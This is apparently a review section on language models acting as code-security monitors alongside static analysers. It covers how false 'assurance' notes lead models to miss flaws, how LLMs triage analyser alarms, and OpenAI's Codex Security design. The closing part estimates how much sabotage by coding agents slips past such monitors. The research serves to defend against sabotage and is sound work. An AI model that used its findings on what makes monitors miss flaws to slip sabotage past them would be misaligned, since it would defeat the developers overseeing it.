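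Deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. These figures come from a phrase-matching rule that misses about a quarter of the disputes. Two other language models labelled a sample of the answers. Across the models in that sample, their labels gave dispute rates of 70% to 81% for false alarms and 43% to 50% for false assurances. Qwen-plus, by contrast, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. When it disputed a false assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases.

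False assurances might simply be harder to refute than false alarms, because a model has to establish that there is no check rather than find one. Liu and Gao tested this by having deepseek-chat judge each claim in the notes, without asking it for a verdict on the function.

| Claim | Number of claims | Refuted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 251 | 76% |
| False alarm | 428 | 79% |
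| True assurance | 203 | 2% |
| True warning | 488 | 45% |

The model could therefore refute most false assurances when the task was to check them. The difficulty of refuting them still seems to play some part. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the fixed functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the flawed ones. A single false assurance that the model fails to refute may be enough to hide the flaw.

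The model also rejected 45% of the true warnings (last row of the table), so its readiness to dispute alarms comes partly from general scepticism rather than careful checking. A true warning here means only that the function itself lacks a guarantee, which its callers may provide, so rejecting one does not necessarily mean the model missed a flaw.

Rejecting real alarms does cause misses, however, when a model can discard an analyser's warnings. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested coding agents in this role. On a set of small Java test programs, four analysers together flagged 98% of the harmless programs, and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 reduced this to 6%. But the same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. It dismissed about 1% of the SQL injection flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws.

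That pattern suggests that the agent could trace data well enough but misjudged what counts as a flaw. It often treated warnings about weak cryptography and hashing as advice on good practice. Other triage results have been better. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods at the Chinese technology company Tencent on 433 real warnings, of which 328 were false. The best methods combined a model with further static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings while keeping most of the correct ones. Those warnings concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds accesses and division by zero, where there is less room for opinion about what counts as a flaw.

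Models may also check alarms only when their task is to judge code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models wrote programs guided by an analyser's warnings. The analyser flagged a network setting that the programs needed to work. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave priority to the task. A false alarm that a monitor would reject could therefore still do damage if the pipeline passes it to the coding agent for repair.

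### Rewording the notes and checking them separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. At first, the best seemed to be rewording each assurance as a claim to verify. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions from 64% to 82%. The increase was highly significant even after a correction for having tried four methods.

The improvement then failed to replicate on 66 flawed functions that the researchers had set aside, where detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They had chosen the wording because it did best on the first set of functions, and a method chosen that way usually does less well on new ones. A developer who adjusts a monitor's instructions until its score improves on a fixed set of examples can likewise expect a smaller improvement on new code.

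Two other changes to the prompt did little. Telling the models to quote the relevant code before relying on a note gave a gain that was not significant. Printing the source line next to each note that cited it had no effect, even though the printed line contradicted the false assurance.

The researchers then developed further methods on a separate set of 237 pairs. The best method had two steps. First, the model checked each claim against the code, quoted the line that decided it and marked the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. Then, in a new request, the researchers asked the model for a verdict on the function and put the refuted claims in a separate list of claims that the code contradicts. This method raised detection on this set from 59% to 72%, while leaving out the refuted claims raised detection by only six points.

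For the final test, Liu and Gao fixed the method and their predictions in advance and ran it once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances in the notes, deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions rose from 0.54 to 0.66. It found 23 flaws that it had missed before, but missed six that it had previously found. Its accuracy with true notes did not change.

For qwen-plus, accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.84, but the gain was not significant. Its accuracy on flawed functions with true notes fell by 0.05, also not significantly, so the method may reduce some models' accuracy on such functions. The gains for deepseek-chat and qwen-plus are too uncertain to show that the method works better for deepseek-chat.

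False assurances had seemed not to affect qwen-plus on the first set of functions, but on the new ones they lowered its detection from 89% to 78%. Deepseek-chat's detection fell by six points on the new functions, a drop that was not significant. Across all the sets each model was run on, combined, both lost about eight points. A test on about 80 functions is evidently too small to show that a particular model resists false assurances.

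With separate checking, deepseek-chat found more flaws after false assurances (66%) than with true notes in the ordinary format (about 60%), probably because refuting an assurance alerted the model to a specific missing check. Every false assurance in the experiment concerned an operation near the flaw, so the refutations pointed to the right place. A real analyser's mistaken guarantees would often concern operations that are safe for some other reason, and refuting those could cause false alarms.

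Separate checking doubles the number of requests to the model, though the first answer in each pair is short. True notes were more useful when deepseek-chat first gave a verdict without them and then reconsidered it with them. With this method, all the true notes together raised its accuracy by a significant five points on the development set. The method did little against false assurances, and combining it with separate checking did not give the sum of their gains.

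A developer can also use program analysis to check the model's judgement. In *VulnSAGE* (2026), the model classifies an analyser's warning as a real flaw or a false alarm and lists the relations in the code that its judgement depends on. Program analysis then checks those relations. Tests at run time reproduced 25 of the flaws that VulnSAGE confirmed, compared with three for an earlier system that adopted the model's verdict without this check. The model and the program analysis each do the part they are better at, but the analysis does not check relations that the model leaves out.

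### Omissions rather than misreadings

Liu and Gao read the answers from their trial on 30 pairs and found that the model's statements about individual lines were almost always correct. Its errors were in what it left out and how it judged the code, and in several cases it abandoned a correct judgement because of a note. This is consistent with the checking experiment, in which the model wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances. If models read short functions correctly wherever they look, that would explain why true notes about the same code added so little.

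On this evidence, what a monitor misses in short functions depends more on which operations the model examines than on the property involved, such as a bound or a null check. If so, making the model check each operation would help more than giving it an analyser's description of the code. The analyser's guarantees also need more scrutiny than its warnings, because a guarantee can lead the model to skip an operation entirely.

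Hu and colleagues give a less favourable account of how well models read code. Models had to fill in a structured record for each verdict. About half of these records left out or invented a relevant variable or operation, and 39% contained a faulty change of state, such as marking memory as freed at a step that doesn't free it. The omissions agree with Liu and Gao, but the faulty state changes are misreadings or inventions. Some of the errors may come from the demanding format, since a model can understand a function and still fill in a long form badly.

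The accounts also cover partly different code. About two thirds of the flaws that Hu and colleagues tested concern how programs allocate and release memory or other resources, which requires a model to track a changing state. The rest are null pointer errors. For much of the code in Liu and Gao's study, a model has the simpler task of determining whether a check comes before an operation. CoRe's results fall between the two, because the models it tested often answered correctly about a given pair of lines but left out many connections when they had to list them. Liu and Gao's experiment therefore does not show that models have no trouble with structure in general.

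### Beyond single functions

The functions in the main comparisons have at most 150 lines, and the models saw them without their callers or the functions they call. The false notes were also easy to refute because each cited a line in the function. A real analyser's mistaken guarantee may depend on code elsewhere, which the model would have to find first, so false assurances could have a larger effect in practice. However, a real analyser probably makes far fewer such mistakes near a flaw than the experiment introduced, and the study gives no estimate of how often they occur.

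An agent that can open other files may be better at checking claims. Xiong and Zhang tested this on 50 warnings about recent C and C++ projects, 22 of them false. Claude Sonnet 4 identified 8 of the false warnings when it had to answer at once and 21 when it worked as an agent. It still identified only 8 when it was given all the files the agent had opened but had one chance to answer, so the gain came from searching step by step, not from having more code to read. Many of the additional false warnings that the agent identified were about variables reported as unused, which a model can check by searching for the variable's name. The advantage may therefore be smaller for subtler warnings.

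The experiment includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and nine of the eleven configurations ran without reasoning. Some evidence suggests that newer American models also defer to tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that agents received from web searches, other models and code execution. Across 14 models, the agents repeated a plausible false search result in 68% of cases. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in roughly half of cases. The questions were factual ones that a model can't settle by reading code.

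The arithmetic tasks are a closer comparison, because the models could work out most of the answers themselves. They still repeated false results from running code in 36% of cases. When two Qwen models did this, their reasoning noted a conflict about nine times out of ten, and usually mentioned the correct value as well, before they gave the false one. So failing to look is not the only cause of deference. Telling six models to verify conflicting results lowered their rate only from 40% to 30%.

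The same six models repeated the false output much less often, in less than 4% of cases, when they received it as text in the prompt instead of as the result of their own tool call. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model could run code, so Yang and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to how the output was presented. Liu and Gao put their notes in the prompt, so if the same pattern holds for static analysis, an agent that runs the analyser itself may accept its mistakes more readily than their models did.

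## Running an analyser beside the model: the dispute over Codex Security

Liu and Gao gave their models an analyser's notes together with the code. OpenAI decided against this for Codex Security, an agent that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced the agent as Aardvark in October 2025, then renamed it and released it as a research preview on March 6, 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Aardvark*. Ten days later, OpenAI explained the design in *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026). SAST, or static application security testing, means running a static analyser to find security flaws.

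Unlike Codex Security, many research systems start from an analyser's alarms, so their results bear on OpenAI's reasons for not doing so. The question matters more for screening now than it did in March, because Codex Security now does something close to a monitor's job. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that the company published the command-line tool's code in July but kept access to the scanner restricted. By the end of September, the cloud version was reviewing new changes as developers saved them and preparing fixes, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*.

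### A check made before decoding

OpenAI mainly argues that the hardest vulnerabilities usually aren't data-flow problems. They occur where the code contains a check that doesn't guarantee what the rest of the program relies on. The company's example is a web application that receives an address, compares it with a list of permitted patterns, then decodes it and sends the user there.

```python
1  def follow(request):
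2      address = request.json["redirect_url"]
3      if not on_allowed_list(address):
4          return error_page()
5      return redirect(url_decode(address))
```

Web addresses can contain codes in place of characters, such as `%2F` for a slash. Line 3 checks the text with the codes still in it, and line 5 decodes them before using the text, so the program uses text it hasn't checked. Decoding before the check would fix this.

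A taint analyser can follow the address from line 2 to line 5. It reports nothing if its rules accept line 3 as a sanitiser, and otherwise it warns about both this version and the repaired one. To tell the two versions apart, a reviewer has to work out which strings the list permits and what decoding can turn them into. OpenAI cites a 2024 case in the web framework Express, where malformed addresses could get past common lists of permitted sites because of the way Express encoded them.

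The example is convincing, but OpenAI gives no figures for how many hard vulnerabilities are like it. Some cases from earlier sections, such as the PHP flaws and missing authorisation, support OpenAI's position because they didn't mainly involve tracing tainted data. But agents also missed many ordinary taint flaws in real projects, so they don't trace data reliably.

It is also unclear how much better models are at judging such checks. In the test by Neef and colleagues, no model found the similar flaw in Responsive Lightbox, the WordPress plugin that changes text after cleaning it.

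### Three reasons against starting from a report

OpenAI's first reason is that a list of findings shows where another tool has already looked. An agent that starts from the list may spend too much effort in the same places and miss kinds of flaw that the tool can't represent. In the system that Wu and colleagues tested, for example, the model never received most of the known flaws in Pillow. But that model could judge only the places it received, while an agent with a report in its prompt can still search elsewhere, so the report may limit it less.

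The second reason is that findings contain hidden assumptions, such as that a certain function makes data safe. OpenAI worries that these assumptions lead the agent to confirm or dismiss findings instead of investigating. Several models missed flaws when Liu and Gao gave them false assurances, which is direct evidence for this concern.

OpenAI's third reason is that when an agent starts from a report, its developers can't easily tell which findings came from the report and which are the agent's own. This is a good reason for a company that wants to improve its agent, but it matters less to a customer, who mainly needs to know what the whole set-up finds. Researchers can also separate the agent's contribution from the report's by running the agent with and without the report. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so it supports its case only with argument and examples.

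None of the three reasons counts against running an analyser separately and merging the findings afterwards. OpenAI's documentation recommends something close to that. OpenAI's *FAQ* answers the question of whether the product replaces SAST with "No. Codex Security complements SAST." It says existing analysers provide "broad deterministic coverage", meaning they apply the same rules everywhere and give the same result each time. The March post likewise calls analysers excellent at enforcing coding standards and catching straightforward source-to-sink flows.

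Codex Security also uses conventional program analysis once it has found a possible problem. It can extract a small piece of the code and run it on many generated inputs. For complicated conditions it can call Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. OpenAI finds Z3 especially useful for integer overflows. The agent then tries to reproduce the problem in an isolated copy of the program. According to the FAQ, a problem it can't reproduce stays on the list, marked as unvalidated. The disagreement is therefore about which tool should determine where to look. There are at least three other ways to divide the work.

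### The model judges the analyser's alarms

In the most common combination, which OpenAI rejected, an analyser raises alarms and a model decides which to keep. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* describes BugLens, a system of this kind that Li, Zhang and colleagues built and tried on drivers in an Android version of Linux. A short invented function shows how it works.

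```c
1  int cap(int strict, int n) {
2      if (strict && n > 10) n = 10;
3      return n; }
```

Suppose an analyser warns that a user's number passes through `cap` and is then used as an array index. BugLens first has the model ignore all checks and assume that an attacker can choose any number. If no number could do harm, BugLens drops the warning. Kernel code contains many such harmless cases, including time counters that overflow by design. An attacker who could choose any array index could do harm, so BugLens keeps this warning.

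The model next works out when the program reaches the array access, collects the checks on the way, and writes down what each check guarantees and under which condition. Here, `n` is at most 10 if `strict` is on and has no limit if `strict` is off. The alarm stands unless the program reaches the array only with `strict` on. A reviewer who noticed only that a check exists would dismiss the alarm.

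BugLens also gives the model worked examples of the difference between stopping on a bad value and replacing it, which models often get wrong. Suppose `u` is `v + 1`. If the program stops whenever `u` is negative, `v` must be at least −1 after that check. If the program instead replaces a negative `u` with 0, `v` can still have any value.

The analyser Suture raised 251 alarms, of which 24 were real. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, BugLens kept all 24 and nine of the 227 false ones, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72. Suture's developers had reviewed the same alarms partly by hand and wrongly dismissed four of the real bugs. BugLens took about two minutes per alarm and cost ten cents or less for each.

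The result depended heavily on the model. The next table compares BugLens with simply asking the model whether each alarm is a real bug. It covers 120 of the alarms, 22 of them real.

| Model | Simple question: real bugs lost | Simple question: false alarms kept | BugLens: real bugs lost | BugLens: false alarms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
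| o1 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

The procedure that helped o3-mini made Gemini and Claude dismiss more than half of the real bugs. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that these two models became overconfident once they had found something that looked like a check. The researchers chose o3-mini as their main model because it did best on this task, so its perfect score is probably somewhat inflated. Even a method that wrongly dismisses one real bug in ten would keep all 22 about 10% of the time.

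*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) had ten models judge alarms from CodeQL. For each alarm, the models received the path CodeQL traced, the code along it, and a short list of dangerous and harmless patterns for that kind of weakness. The real-world part of the test had 58 alarms from seven Java projects, and 23 of the alarms pointed to real weaknesses.

The headline result, a recall of 0.914 for GPT-5, is easy to misread. The paper defines recall in the usual way, as the share of real vulnerabilities found, but the figures fit the share of false alarms removed, which for GPT-5 was 32 of 35. Its precision of 1 then means that it dismissed no real vulnerabilities. The small open model gpt-oss-20b has a published recall of 0.943, which under the usual definition would mean it lost about one of the 23 real vulnerabilities. Together with its precision of 0.868, that figure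 instead corresponds to removing 33 false alarms and dismissing five real vulnerabilities.

GPT-5's result is very good, but the test is small, and 29 of the 35 false alarms came from two projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed only eight false alarms. Replacing a simpler prompt with the full instructions raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.621 to 0.955 but lowered Gemini's from 0.615 to 0.372. In both studies, instructions that greatly helped one model harmed another, so a developer who switches models has to test the whole procedure again.

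The study at Tencent by Du and colleagues comes closest to the conditions a monitor works under, because the company's analyser scans every change before it goes into the code. A developer checks each alarm, and a second person rechecks those the developer dismissed. Each check takes about ten minutes. In the best method, LLM4PFA, conventional analysis extracts the conditions along a path through the code, and a language model reasons about whether they can all be true at once. The table shows how it did on the 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms.

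| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% |

Even with Claude, the method missed about 13 real bugs, and with GPT-4o it missed 26. Du and colleagues say companies expect a level of 90%, and conclude that people still have to do some of the review. The alarms that every method got wrong came from functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditions. This agrees with CoRe's finding that conditions make code harder to follow.

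If an over-approximating analyser raises no alarm, then no data flows from a listed source to a listed sink, provided its assumptions about the program hold. Its alarms may be false, however. If a model reviews only those alarms, the guarantee still holds wherever the analyser raised none, but it doesn't cover the alarms the model dismisses.

This combination also can't find anything the analyser missed. If an analyser finds 14% of flaws, as CodeQL did in the Java projects discussed earlier, and a model keeps 88% of the analyser's correct alarms, the two together find about 12%. OpenAI's worry about narrowing applies fully here. The design works well for saving reviewers' time, but it would be very weak as the only screen for sabotage.

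### The model supplies the analyser's specifications

Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, gave the model an earlier part of the work. They observe that CodeQL traces data well but often lacks information about which functions matter. CodeQL's makers have described by hand the sources and sinks in more than 360 modules of popular Java libraries, but real projects use many others.

In one of the paper's examples, the cron-utils library checks whether a piece of text is a valid schedule. If it isn't, the library puts the text into an error message and passes the message to a function that runs part of it as code. A user who controls the schedule can therefore run code on the server. CodeQL missed this vulnerability because its specifications listed neither where the text enters nor the function that runs it.

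IRIS has a model supply the missing labels. CodeQL first lists the outside functions a project calls and the inputs of the project's public functions, and the model labels each one for one kind of weakness. For cron-utils, CodeQL then reported eight paths. The model reviewed them, removing five false ones and keeping the real one.

On 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. The labels doubled recall, but IRIS still missed more than half of the vulnerabilities, and on average about 85% of its warnings were false, compared with about 90% for CodeQL alone. In a later test by Li and colleagues, general coding agents found far more Java vulnerabilities than IRIS did, which suggests that IRIS's design suited the models of 2024 better than those of 2026.

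The analyser still does all the tracing in IRIS, so it doesn't matter at this stage if the model loses track of a value after three assignments. If the labels are complete and CodeQL can analyse all the code, it reports every flow between them. But nothing checks whether the labels are complete, and a missing label produces no alert, whereas an unnecessary one causes false alarms that people notice. The model's final review can also dismiss a real path, as in BugLens. IRIS has no labels for sanitisers, so in the decoding example the final review would have to judge line 3.

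*Less Is More* (2026), a paper on tools that answer questions about code, compares such systems by how much of the work the model controls. It places IRIS at one end, because the model only fills in labels. At the other end is QLCoder, in which an agent writes whole CodeQL queries from descriptions of known vulnerabilities. All its queries ran, and 53.4% succeeded. QLCoder's developers found that results got worse when the agent could compile and run queries without limit, because it did so too often. This is some evidence for giving the model a narrow task, but the systems differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

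### The model guesses and a checker proves

Nobody verifies the model's answers in IRIS, so a missing label goes unnoticed. Kishor and colleagues verify their model's answers with the checker for taint summaries described earlier. Their running example is a Go function that receives a web request and a log, reads the request, writes part of it to the log, and returns an error value.

The model's summary lists one possible data flow, from the request to the log. The summary is sound only if none of the other three conceivable flows can happen.

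| Flow that must not happen | Why it can't |
|---|---|
| From the request to the returned value | The returned value is always empty or a fixed error text |
| From the log to the returned value | The same |
| From the log to the request | The function that reads the request never receives the log, and the one that writes the log never changes the request |

The function that reads the request may be thousands of lines long, and following data through it could take minutes. The checker can skip this step and assume that everything in the request affects everything in the function's output, because even then none of the forbidden flows would occur. A quick pointer analysis is enough to show that the logging function leaves the request unchanged. In general, the fewer flows a summary contains, the more the checker has to rule out.

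The checker completed the proof for 93% of the 2,535 methods without finding any language feature that could undermine it. For another 2%, it completed the proof but found such a feature in the code involved. The remaining 5% are the failures mentioned earlier. They all came from the project with the most methods, where the agent had given up on correcting some summaries. A summary may still be correct when its proof fails, because the pointer analysis may have been too coarse.

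This guarantee is the strongest of the three, because a model's mistake can't silently hide a flow. The proof fails if the model leaves out a flow, and adding one that doesn't exist causes at most a false alarm. The proof also doesn't depend on who wrote the summary, so a developer could use even a model they don't trust.

The proof assumes that the program never has two threads accessing the same memory at once without coordination, and that it doesn't manipulate memory directly or use reflection, which lets a program inspect and call its own parts by name. It also assumes that existing descriptions of Go's standard library are correct. The method leaves out implicit flows, so the checker ignores what the caller in the example learns about the request from whether the function returns an error.

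The proof also applies only to one version of one program, since a change elsewhere can add a new method that behaves differently. The developer therefore has to repeat the check after every change. The check took between 2 and 141 seconds on the six programs, which is fast enough for routine screening. The model doesn't have to rewrite its summaries as long as they stay valid.

However, the checker proves only where data can go. In the decoding example, a correct summary would show the address flowing from the request to the redirect in both the flawed program and the repaired one.

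### What better specifications don't solve

Taint analysis can also miss memory errors. An ordinary taint label records where data came from, but doesn't directly capture whether the program has already freed the memory that holds it, or which other names refer to that memory. *ARQ* (2026), a system that refines CodeQL queries for C and C++, targets memory lifetime and aliasing for this reason.

Some flaws depend on what the program is for. OpenAI lists gaps in authorisation, ways to skip a step in a procedure, and programs that reach a state their developers thought impossible. An analyser could check for these if someone wrote down what must always be true, such as that only the customer an invoice belongs to can open it, but few projects have such a list.

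CodeQL needs a project that compiles completely, so Du and colleagues left IRIS out of their study at Tencent. An alert can also vanish when someone rewrites the code without removing the flaw. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) examines this problem for CodeQL's taint tracking.

### How much a second reviewer adds

A developer who accepts OpenAI's reasons can still run an analyser separately and act on a warning from either tool. How much the analyser adds depends on whether both tools miss the same flaws. In the Java projects that Li and colleagues used, Claude Code found 127 of 155 flaws (82%) and CodeQL found 22 (14%).

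If the misses were independent, CodeQL would be as likely to find a flaw that Claude Code missed as one that it found. The chance that both miss a flaw would be 0.1806 × 0.8581, or about 0.155, so together they would find about 84.5% of the flaws. CodeQL would add about four of the 28 flaws that Claude Code missed. Given only the two recalls, CodeQL could add anywhere from none, if Claude Code also found every flaw that CodeQL did, to all 22 that CodeQL found, which would bring the total to 96%.

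In practice the tools' findings overlap, as the project-scale test showed, and the gain from running both is usually smaller than it would be if their findings were independent. The main reason is that some flaws are easier for every reviewer to find. In an invented example, 100 flaws are easy and 100 are hard. An agent finds 98 of the easy ones and 66 of the hard ones, a recall of 82%. An analyser finds 28 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, a recall of 14%.

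These recalls are almost the same as the real ones. But only two of the 36 flaws that the agent missed are easy, and the analyser has a 28% chance of finding each of those two. On average, the analyser adds about half a flaw, while the formula for independent misses predicts five. Combined recall is therefore 82.3% instead of the formula's 84.5%.

An analyser adds more when the cause of the model's misses doesn't affect the analyser. If a model stops listing path traversals after two good examples, any tool that checks every file operation can still find the rest. An analyser with low recall can therefore be more useful than one with high recall that only repeats the model's findings. To tell whether an analyser is worth running, a developer has to count the flaws that only the analyser found.

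### When sabotage is rare

The calculation also has to include false alarms. Suppose coding agents submit 10,000 changes, 10 of them sabotaged, and a monitor catches 80% of the sabotaged changes but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Changes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 108 |

Only 8 of the 108 alarms are real, or about 7%. Catching all ten sabotaged changes would increase that share only to 9%, because the 100 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be real at 80% recall, the monitor could flag only 8 of the 9,990 harmless changes, or 0.08%. Better recall still matters because it lets less sabotage through. If the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each sabotaged change, at least one of the ten gets through 89% of the time.

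Suppose the developer adds an analyser that flags 14% of sabotaged changes and 1% of harmless ones, and that the two tools' errors are independent. If a warning from either tool stops a change, the developer catches 0.3 more sabotaged changes on average but gets 99 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls to 4%. If both tools have to warn, about half of the alarms are real, but the pair catches only 11% of the sabotage. Neither rule is attractive with an analyser this weak unless it flags far fewer than 1% of harmless changes or finds sabotage that the monitor systematically misses.

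A second model could instead review the 108 alarms. If it did as well as LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 did at Tencent, it would keep seven of the eight real alarms and six of the 100 false ones. More than half of the remaining alarms would then be real, and checking them at ten minutes each would take people about two hours instead of 18. But the developer would catch 70% of the sabotage instead of 80%. With GPT-4o's rates, three quarters of the remaining alarms would be real, but the developer would catch only 60% of the sabotage.

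Those rates come from three simple kinds of accidental bug that Tencent's analyser had flagged. A model that reviews another model's alarms may share some of its mistakes, and a deliberate flaw may look more harmless than an accidental one, so the reviewing model could dismiss a larger share of real alarms. A developer can measure that share by having people check a random sample of the dismissed alarms.
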